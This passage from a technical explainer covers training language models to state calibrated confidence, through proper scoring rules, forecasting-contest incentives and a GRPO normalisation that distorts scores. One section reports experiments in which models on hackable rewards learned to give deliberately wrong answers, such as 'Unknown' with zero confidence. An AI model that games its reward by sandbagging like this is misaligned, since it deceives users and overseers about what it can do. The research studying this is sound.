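A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. On HotpotQA such a judge reached an ECE of 0.07, not far behind RLCR, and on mathematics it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. But this requires running two models, and the judge did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks.

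RLCR's results on those tasks are much weaker than on HotpotQA. An ECE of 0.21 is too high for a user who has to decide whether to rely on a single answer. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to the same question, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 1, even though at most one answer could be right. The proof establishes which report earns the highest reward on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will report the same way on other kinds of questions.

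### Deliberate wrong answering in experiments

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when the reward allows it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model above, with different rewards on several sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the trained models answered correctly. The modified HotpotQA has two paragraphs removed at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems.

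| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 if right, plus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| 1 if right, plus log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
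| 1 if right, plus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |

When the Brier or log score was the only reward, the models almost completely stopped giving correct answers. Towards the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With twice the Brier score, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell most on hard questions. Compared with the model rewarded only for right answers, the model gave about 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. This fits the algebra, since the best answer to a hard question more often has a probability below 0.5. The log score reduced accuracy more at every level, as one would expect from its higher break-even point of 0.65. A developer who looked only at calibration might miss the problem, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

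The results on the other question sets do not fit as neatly. On DeepMath, both rewards led the model to give up on easy questions as well as hard ones. On hard BigMath problems, doubling the Brier score did almost no harm, although the model must have had a less than 0.5 chance of being right on many of them. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs removed, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Tan and colleagues do not settle exactly when this behaviour appears.

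Average accuracy may be part of the explanation, although Tan and colleagues do not propose it. A model that cannot yet tell which questions it will get right does best to state the same confidence on all of them, and its average accuracy then determines whether answering earns more reward than giving up. On DeepMath, the model rewarded only for right answers got between 39% and 53% right, depending on difficulty. That average is below or close to both break-even points, so giving up on every question earns at least about as much as trying. On the original HotpotQA it got 66% right, just above both break-even points. In the modified version, the model can often see that a needed paragraph is missing, so it can give up on some questions and answer others.

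Rewards that passed the theoretical test generally kept accuracy close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers. The main exception was the reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained on it got only 33% right, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for right answers. This reward does favour the likeliest answer, so the result suggests that a reward with the right maximum can still be hard to learn from.

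The log score can also be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 before adding the bonus of 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong then has a higher expected reward than the best answer only if the best answer's chance of being right is below roughly 1 in 200. Accuracy did not fall. Limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the incentive to give a wrong answer even in those cases.

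### Training the confidence alone

Developers can avoid the problem by not rewarding the answer. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model produce its answer first and then adjust only how it states its confidence. When the model is about to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, they read the probability it gives to each number. The loss is the average of the numbers' Brier losses, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the answer is wrong, a model equally likely to write 90 or 10 has a loss of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

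This average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single number closest to the actual chance that the model's answer is right. The method needs no repeated sampling, since one answer is enough to compute the loss for every number the model might have written. Li and colleagues used only 2,000 training questions and about four minutes on four graphics processors.

The results varied widely between models trained with the same proper loss. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the course of training. They also trained Llama to state its confidence in answers from GPT-4o, a larger model whose weights they could not change. Across five sets of questions, Llama's confidences had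 an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own.

Rewarding Doubt, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the reward is a log score on the stated confidence, with a capped penalty and no separate term for accuracy. Damani and colleagues warn that such a reward can harm accuracy, particularly in larger models, which may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Capping the penalty does not prevent this, because an answer that is certain to be wrong still earns the best possible score when its stated confidence is zero.

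### Five proper scores on the same forecasts

A model forecasting events in the news cannot choose an outcome that is easier to predict, so a proper score can serve as the whole reward. The same report is best under every proper score, but the choice of score still matters because training is finite and the scores differ in how strongly they reward an improvement at each point on the probability scale.

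Turtel and colleagues compared five scores on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Three were the Brier, log and spherical scores, and the other two came from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near one half. The yes-or-no questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a ceasefire would be signed by a certain date, and the model saw only news from before the forecast. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and the answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions. The model made five forecasts for each test question.

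| Training reward | Brier loss | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

A forecaster that always reported 28.5% would have had a Brier loss of 0.204 on these questions. The original model did somewhat better, and training on any of the five scores roughly or nearly doubled its advantage. Turtel and colleagues found that all five improvements in Brier loss were statistically significant, although the one for Beta(8,8) was less certain than the others.

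Calibration differed more. The ECE fell by between 48% and 61% under four of the scores but by only about 13% under Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8) penalises a small error about 1,300 times as heavily at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.1, so it gave the model almost no reward for getting low probabilities right. This probably limited the improvement, because most of the events in the news questions did not happen. Beta(8,8) resembles the scores that Merkle and Steyvers called practically non-strict.

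The smaller differences in the table are less trustworthy, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one model for most of the scores. Training is partly random, for example in which responses the model samples, so another run could come out differently. When they trained three models each on the log and Brier scores, the order of the two reversed. The log-trained models had an average Brier loss of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662, while single runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The comparison also does not hold the amount of computation fixed, because the model trained on Beta(8,8) averaged about 2,700 tokens per forecast and the one trained on the spherical score about 360.

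Two differences between the log and Brier scores remained after the extra runs. Each of the three log-trained models had a better log score than any of the three Brier-trained ones. The gains also had different causes, according to a statistical model of the errors. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant evidence, while the log-trained models had less random variation in their forecasts. Averaging several forecasts removes much of the random variation, so the Brier-trained model might suit a user who can average several, and the log-trained model one who has to act on a single forecast.

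## Contests and rewards based on rank

When Turtel and colleagues trained models on news questions, they rewarded each forecast with its own score. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), human forecasters are rarely paid their scores outside experimental labs, and most forecasting competitions instead add up each entrant's scores and give a prize, or just a title, to whoever ranks first. A forecaster who wants the prize has to beat the others, and reporting honestly is often not the best way to do that.

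### Two forecasters and one prize

Suppose two forecasters answer a single question, both have a credence of 0.6, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.6, they tie, and a coin toss decides the winner, so each has a 0.5 chance. If one reports 0.61 instead, she has the better score whenever the claim is true, so she wins with probability 0.6. Any higher report, even 1, gives her the same chance, because the prize depends only on whose score is better, not on the size of the difference.

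The rival can reply with 0.62, and the reports keep rising until both are 1. At that point neither forecaster can go higher, and a lower report would win only if the claim were false. Each again has an even chance of winning, and the organiser has two reports of 1 for a claim that both forecasters consider 60% likely.

With more entrants, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, Bob wins, and if it doesn't, Charlie wins. Alice's forecast is exactly right, but she can win only by reporting a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, which raises her chance from zero to about one half.

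### How far to exaggerate

Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster who receives a proper score and also wants to do better than a rival. It finds that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

A simple calculation along these lines, though not one of theirs, shows where the exaggeration comes from. A forecaster has credence p and gets her Brier score, plus a bonus B if she beats one rival. She thinks the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether or not the claim is true. Raising her report q by a small amount e changes her expected Brier score by 2(p − q)e, as before. It also moves her past the rival with probability e, which wins her the bonus if the claim is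 true and loses it if the claim is false. That is worth B(2p − 1)e. The two effects balance at

q = p + B(p − ½).

With a credence of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.2, the best report is 0.74. There is no reason to exaggerate at a credence of one half, but the exaggeration grows as the credence moves away from that point, until the report reaches 0 or 1.

If the base rate is one half and the rival makes calibrated reports based on separate evidence, the same forecaster should instead report 0.80. Exaggerating changes who wins only when the rival's report is close to hers. If separate evidence has also led the rival to about 0.7, the two pieces of evidence together make the claim about 84% likely, so exaggerating is most likely to help her in the cases where it affects the result.

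Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that wanting to win can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows how much the forecasters care about winning can correct for this, for example by reading 0.74 as 0.70. In the pure contest with one prize and no Brier payment, a forecaster with any credence above one half reports 1, so the decision-maker cannot recover the exact credence from the report.

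### More questions and more rivals

A longer contest usually helps the honest forecaster. Suppose forecasters compete on a set of fair coin flips, and one honestly reports 0.5 every time while all her rivals guess 0 or 1 at random. Her Brier loss is always 0.25. A guesser's loss is the share of flips he gets wrong, so he beats her if he gets fewer than a quarter wrong. The table gives the chance that she beats all of them.

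| Questions | 10 guessers | 100 guessers | 1,000 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 30 | 97% | 77% | 7% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 98% | 86% |

Each guesser's chance of a lucky run falls roughly exponentially with the number of questions, while the chance that at least one guesser has such a run grows at most in proportion to the number of guessers. A contest with ten times as many entrants therefore needs only a fixed number of extra questions to offset the added risk.

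But a longer contest doesn't help when forecasters have the same beliefs. If two forecasters assign the same probability to every outcome, honest reports produce a tie however many questions there are. If one of them instead changes a single report from 0.95 to 0.96, that forecaster wins with probability 0.95.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated less artificial contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every quantity competed with 30 others over five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her five forecasts. The incentive to distort one forecast was much weaker in contests longer than about ten questions.

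Another simulation by Sempere and Lawsen had 35 forecasters and ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters changed their report on the question they were least certain about to 0 or 1 at random. This group reached the top five most often. Ten equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, even less often than ten whose reports were far less accurate. The exact figures depend on the mix of forecasters that Sempere and Lawsen chose, and some forecasters must finish in the top five even when none of them has much skill.

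### When the leader copies the field

A forecaster who is already ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose one question remains and the leader's total Brier loss is 0.10 lower than her only rival's. Her credence in the claim is 0.9, and she expects the rival to report 0.5. If she honestly reports 0.9 and the claim turns out false, her loss on the question is 0.81 and the rival's is 0.25, so the rival wins the prize. If she also reports 0.5, their losses on the question are equal and she is certain to win.

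The rival needs to report a different probability from the leader's. If she reports 0.5 and the claim is true, he overtakes her with any report above about 0.61. So if both have a credence of 0.9 and she has already committed to 0.5, his honest report of 0.9 happens to give him a 90% chance of winning. The leader can be safe only if she can see or predict his report.

At the start of a contest with many entrants, hardly anyone is in the leader's position. In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, an entrant in a basketball forecasting contest argues that predictions close to the average entry reduce the chance of a top-five place, even when they are the true odds.

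### The basketball entrant who modelled his rivals

That contest is March Machine Learning Mania, which the data-science platform Kaggle runs every year on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants build statistical models that give a probability for every possible pairing of teams. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. Witkowski and colleagues quote him as saying that he then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

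*wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that reprints part of the interview, gives his own estimates from 10,000 simulations of the tournament and the rival entries. His honest forecasts would have had a 15% chance of winning a prize, and his optimised submission had a 25% chance. The second figure counts two entries, which the rules allowed, so the comparison is not quite fair. His win is also weak evidence that the method works, since any single win could be luck. *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article from his employer, the research organisation Battelle, reports that he accepted this and saw the goal as maximising his luck.

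A statistician's blog post, *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, describes an even simpler strategy, which is to predict one first-round upset with certainty. Using data from the 2014 contest and a few assumptions, it estimates that this would have raised an entry's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. The contest used the log score, which severely penalizes confident mistakes, but that penalty doesn't deter an entrant who only wants to win, because finishing last is no worse for them than finishing tenth.

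The 2017 contest had 442 entrants. By 2026 there were 3,485 entries, according to *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026), whose author came 21st.

Prizes for rank also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. In a contest, sharing a useful article may help a rival, whereas forecasters who are each paid by their absolute score have no reason to keep it secret. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster on the platform Metaculus who had started writing fewer comments for this reason, particularly in tournaments with money at stake.

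### A lottery on each event

A reward can compare forecasters and still be proper. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) reward each forecaster with the difference between her own score and the average score of the others. She cannot change the others' scores, so she still does best by reporting her credence. A comparative reward becomes improper when a small difference in score decides who gets all of it.

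Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without any randomness. A limited number of questions has finitely many combinations of outcomes, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster whose honest report is among them has no reason to prefer it to the others. Witkowski and colleagues solve this by picking the winner partly at random.

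1. After an event, give each of the n forecasters a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier loss.
2. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters.
3. Add 1 and divide by n. The results are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can serve as the odds in a lottery.
4. Draw one forecaster at those odds and award that person the event.
5. Repeat this for every event and give the prize to the forecaster who has won the most events, breaking ties at random.

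For Alice, Bob and Charlie, the odds on a single event are now as follows.

| Forecaster | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.107 | 0.307 |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.507 | 0.307 |

Alice has the best chance, and her average would fall to 0.303 if she claimed certainty. Her chance of winning the event equals her own score divided by n, plus an amount she cannot influence, so it behaves like a proper score.

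Witkowski and colleagues show that without the subtraction, when each forecaster's chance of winning or share of a prize fund is simply proportional to her score, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and she wins with any report below 1. Her report therefore affects her chance of winning only if the event happens, so she does better to report more than 0.5. Her overall chance is about 0.71 if she reports 0.5 and about 0.74 if she reports 0.8.

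With a single event, the lottery rewards honesty whatever a forecaster believes about her rivals. With several events, it does so only if learning the outcome of one event, or her rivals' reports on it, would not change her beliefs about any other event or the reports on it. Witkowski and colleagues call this condition belief independence. Without it, the incentive to be honest can fail because winning an event helps her only when the overall contest is close. If the events are the results of one presidential election in twenty states, a close contest is evidence about how the remaining states went, so she would do better to report her probability given that the contest is close. When events are linked like this, the organiser can pick one event at random and let its lottery decide the whole prize. This restores the incentive to be honest, but the most accurate of n forecasters then wins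 with a probability of at most 2/n.

Unlike paying out scores, the lottery gives a forecaster who dislikes risk no reason to shade her report towards one half, because she can only win or lose. However, the lottery requires a score with a lower limit, and the log score has none. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can always favour the forecaster who is better by the log score.

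### What the lottery costs

If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster wins the event lotteries with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but the number needed can be very large. In one example, 100 forecasters predict 100 events. One forecaster is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each event, so she expects to win two. Each of the others expects to win about one, but with 99 of them, the chance that at least one wins four or more is over 80%.

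Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events the lottery needs grows in proportion to n log n. If everyone reported honestly, simply choosing the highest score would need a number that grows only with log n. They propose a compromise, in which the organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and draws the winner with a probability proportional to

exp(η × total score).

The number η sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. When η is small, no single question can change a forecaster's chance of winning by much, and that chance rises almost in a straight line with her score on the question, so her best report is close to her credence. Frongillo and colleagues show that any report further than 4η from her credence is worse, whatever her rivals do. When η is 0.0025, that distance is one percentage point.

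The table shows how many events their proofs require, with 100 forecasters, for the winner's Brier loss to be within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability.

| Method | Reports | Sufficient number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Honest by assumption | 1,500 |
| Draw weighted by exp(η × total score) | Within 0.01 of honest | 166,000 |
| A lottery on each event | Honest | 444,000 |

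These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer. Still, 0.1 is a coarse standard. A forecaster who reports 0.8 on every flip of a fair coin would meet it, because her expected Brier loss is only 0.09 higher than an honest forecaster's. A standard of 0.02 would multiply all three numbers by 25. The weighted draw also requires the stronger assumption that a forecaster would not change her mind if she saw her rivals' reports. Witkowski and colleagues find that a different contest with the same assumption can reward a report of 0.843 from someone with a credence of 0.8 when her rivals have information of their own.

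Neither method removes the prestige of getting the top score. Sempere and Lawsen note that if forecasters value that prestige more than the money, they will keep exaggerating their probabilities to get it, however the organiser draws the winner.

### Ranking forecasts instead of forecasters

AUROC is the chance that a true claim has a higher reported probability than a false one. It depends only on the order of the reports, just as the contest between two forecasters depends only on which one ranks higher. A model that reports 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1, and so does a model that reports 0.002 and 0.001.

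Honest reports earn the highest expected AUROC. When exactly one of two claims turns out true, it is more likely to be the one with the higher true probability, so the best order is the order of the true probabilities. But any distortion that keeps this order, such as halving or squaring every report, does equally well. In the terms of the first section, AUROC resembles a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. As a training reward, it would not penalize reports for differing from the true probabilities if their order stayed correct.

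Two of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained, on Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), had the same AUROC, although the second had about twice the calibration error. AUROC alone is enough for someone who uses forecasts to decide which ten of a hundred answers to check, but not for someone who must decide whether a 5% risk is too high. A developer who selects a model by AUROC can correct its probabilities afterwards by replacing them with observed frequencies.

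### Choosing the model at the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard of average Brier scores becomes a contest when the top place brings customers or funding, or when a developer keeps only the top model. Without such a reward for rank, listing the scores distorts nothing. Sempere and Lawsen observe that forecasters who happen to exaggerate can rise to the top, and that others may learn from the scores as if they were feedback on accuracy. Both can happen to AI models that are not trying to win, through selection and further training.

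Even among equally good models, the one ranked first has usually been lucky. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.7. On each question, each version reports 0.6 or 0.8 at random, so its expected Brier loss is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for an ideal forecaster. The best of the 20 will have a measured loss of about 0.212 on average, close to the ideal, but its expected loss on new questions is still 0.22.

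A short test also favours erratic models. If we add another 20 versions that report 0.5 or 0.9 at random, their expected loss is 0.25 and their scores vary twice as much as those of the steadier versions. On a test of fewer than about 33 questions, the best erratic version can be expected to beat the best steadier one, although every erratic version is a worse forecaster. With 1,000 versions of each kind, this holds up to about 100 questions. On 500 questions, the steadier versions win comfortably in either case.

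A company that enters many versions of its model therefore improves its chance of winning without improving its forecasts, much as Landgraf did with his second entry. Scoring the winner again on questions not used to choose it removes the benefit of luck. It also removes most of the reward for boldness, as long as people decide whether to use the model based on the new score rather than the original rank.

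## How group-relative training distorts a proper score

The training method can make forecasts compete with each other even when a developer rewards each one with its own Brier or log score. In its standard form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares forecasts and rescales the differences between their scores, and the rescaled reward favours exaggerated probabilities.

### One update, step by step

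Applied to forecasting, standard GRPO, as *DAPO* (2025) describes it, works as follows.

1. The model answers one question several times, often between 4 and 16. Each time it reasons afresh and ends with a probability.
2. A program scores every forecast. The event has only one outcome, so the whole group shares it.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
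5. Training makes forecasts with a positive result, or "advantage", more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and a model's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows how steps 3 and 4 change their Brier scores. The averages weight the case where the event happens by 0.7.

| Report | Minus mean, event happens | Minus mean, event doesn't | Average | Divided, event happens | Divided, event doesn't | Average |
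|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.38 |

After step 3, the honest report still has the highest average. It beats each other report by the squared distance between the two, exactly as under the Brier score. After step 4, the honest report's average is slightly negative, and the report of 0.9 has the highest average.

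### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

The other forecasts in a group do not depend on the one being judged, so subtracting their part of the group's mean score shifts the expected reward of every possible report by the same amount. This shift does not change the expected update, because training cannot make every report more likely at once. The forecast's own score is 1/G of the mean, where G is the group size, so subtracting the mean also removes that fraction of its own reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the expected advantage is therefore (G − 1)/G of its true value, or 3/4 with four forecasts. The expected update points in the same direction but is somewhat smaller.

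### Why dividing is not

In the table's example, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for a false claim three times as much as the reward for a true one. Bereket and Leskovec give an approximate formula for the expected advantage of a report q:

p × (S(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (S(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

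Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. (In practice, developers add a small constant to each divisor so that it is never zero.) The formula assumes a large group. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, they would only change the size of the update. When they differ, training behaves as if the event had a probability of

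(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀),

which is about 0.87 in the example.

When a group has only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation removes the margin between their scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the better forecast then gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. Suppose the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9 and the event's probability is 0.7. The report of 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.4. Without the division, its average would be −0.02. This is the winner-take-all contest of the previous section, in which both forecasters end up claiming certainty.

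Larger groups do not prevent this, as a short calculation (not in either paper) shows. Suppose all the forecasts in a group lie close to some value q. Under any smooth proper score with weight w(q), raising a report by a small amount e gains (1 − q)w(q)e if the event happens and loses q w(q)e if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the scores contains the same factor in each case, so the division cancels it. A higher report then gains as much if the event happens as it loses if it doesn't. This is the linear score, which rewards claiming certainty whenever the probability is above one half. Replacing the Brier score with the log score makes no difference here, because w(q) has canceled.

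The distortion grows during training. If a model's forecasts start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ are equal by symmetry and the advantages are nearly correct. As the forecasts gather around 0.7, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁ and training starts to favour higher reports. Higher reports further increase σ₀ relative to σ₁, so the reports keep rising.

### Why the division seemed safe

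Developers first used GRPO mainly for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong and earns 1 or 0. There the divisor changes how much each question counts, but not which answer is best. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, with large groups, the method in effect maximises 2 arcsin √a instead of a, where a is the model's chance of answering correctly. Both rise with a, but the first gives about five times as much weight to a small improvement at 99% as to one at 50%. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, omits the division to avoid this uneven weighting.

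In forecasting, the same question can have either outcome, and the divisor depends on which one occurs. The distortion should be milder when a model states its confidence in its own answers, because one group can then contain both right and wrong answers, all with the same divisor. If the answers in a group are usually all right or all wrong, the distortion returns.

Dividing also magnifies trivial differences between forecasts. Four forecasts between 0.70 and 0.71 can receive advantages as large as those of four forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds, on tasks other than forecasting, that removing the division helps when rewards are noisy and close together and makes little difference when they are sparse and noise-free.

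### Dice and genes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 yes-or-no questions to 20 categories, gave each category its own probability of a yes, and drew the answers at random. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to select one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on results from an experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to give the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The answer was yes in half the examples, and the test used genes the model had not seen in training.

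The experiments compared GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and with two other methods that do not divide. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean score of the other forecasts in the group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the score and subtracts the prediction.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO | PPO |
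|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, artificial data | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ECE, genes | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, artificial data | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, genes | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, artificial data | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, genes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO pushed every report to 0.99 when the true probability was above one half and to 0.01 when it was below. The ECE of 0.239 is the gap between a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.751. Accuracy was the same for all four methods, because it depends only on whether a report is above or below one half. But discrimination got worse, because a model that reports 0.99 for every likely event cannot separate events with a 60% chance from those with a 95% chance.

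The gene comparison puts standard GRPO at some disadvantage. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three models at the point in training where each did best on separate validation questions. They evaluated the GRPO model at the same point, although its validation score had begun to fall much earlier, because they wanted to see how it changed with further training. A developer who chose the version with the best validation score would have used an earlier one and probably seen less overconfidence.

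### News forecasts with many possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They prove that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces each outcome's probability with one proportional to

probability of the outcome / standard deviation of the scores if it occurs.

(The small constant is again left out.) The target stays correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. The distortion exaggerates the forecast when the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. For example, if a model's reports on a yes-or-no event cluster around 0.4 and the true probability is 0.7, the formula gives a target of about 0.61, which is too cautious. If the reports rise above 0.5, the target rises above 0.7.

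The proof describes a single update for a model with fixed evidence, so it does not establish where a whole training run will end. Ye and colleagues therefore tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched an archive of dated news articles, read some of them, and gave probabilities for events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it on the Brier score and on the log score, each with and without the division, and kept everything else in each pair the same. Each group had 16 forecasts. The table shows results on 3,188 forecasts of 230 later events. The Brier loss sums the squared errors for all options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

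| Training reward | Divided? | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The model's Brier loss was 0.731 before training, and giving every option the same probability would have produced a loss of 0.771. So training on the log score with the division left the model worse than it started, and slightly worse than if it had given every option the same probability.

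Part of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, from which the program could recover no usable probabilities. Each counts as a loss of 2, and the model trained with the division produced 121 of them. Leaving out each model's invalid forecasts reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Under the log reward, the gap hardly changes. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid for both models in a pair, the models trained without the division still had significantly better Brier and log scores.

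In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier loss, miscalibration accounted for most of the difference in loss and discrimination for little of it. The models trained with the division were overconfident in the outcome they rated most likely. The share of questions on which that outcome was correct did not differ significantly, although p-values of 0.099 and 0.114 do not rule out a small effect.

### Staying close to the reference model

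Standard GRPO also penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy made before this stage of training. The penalty helps to keep the model's general behaviour intact, but it means that the score is no longer the whole reward. Vojnovic and Yun set out what the usual form of this penalty does. In the best achievable model, the probability of each response is proportional to

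its probability under the reference model × exp(expected score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose the reference model's reports for a certain kind of event follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true probability is 0.7. With the Brier score as the reward, the formula gives an average report of about 0.83 when β is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library. The average falls to about 0.71 when β is 0.001. These figures are only a guide because GRPO's own penalty has a slightly different form. Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty of 0.001 on the gene data and still got well-calibrated models once they removed the division. Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the penalty when they compared five proper scores, so that the scores alone would determine the incentive.

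### Limits on extreme probabilities and invalid answers

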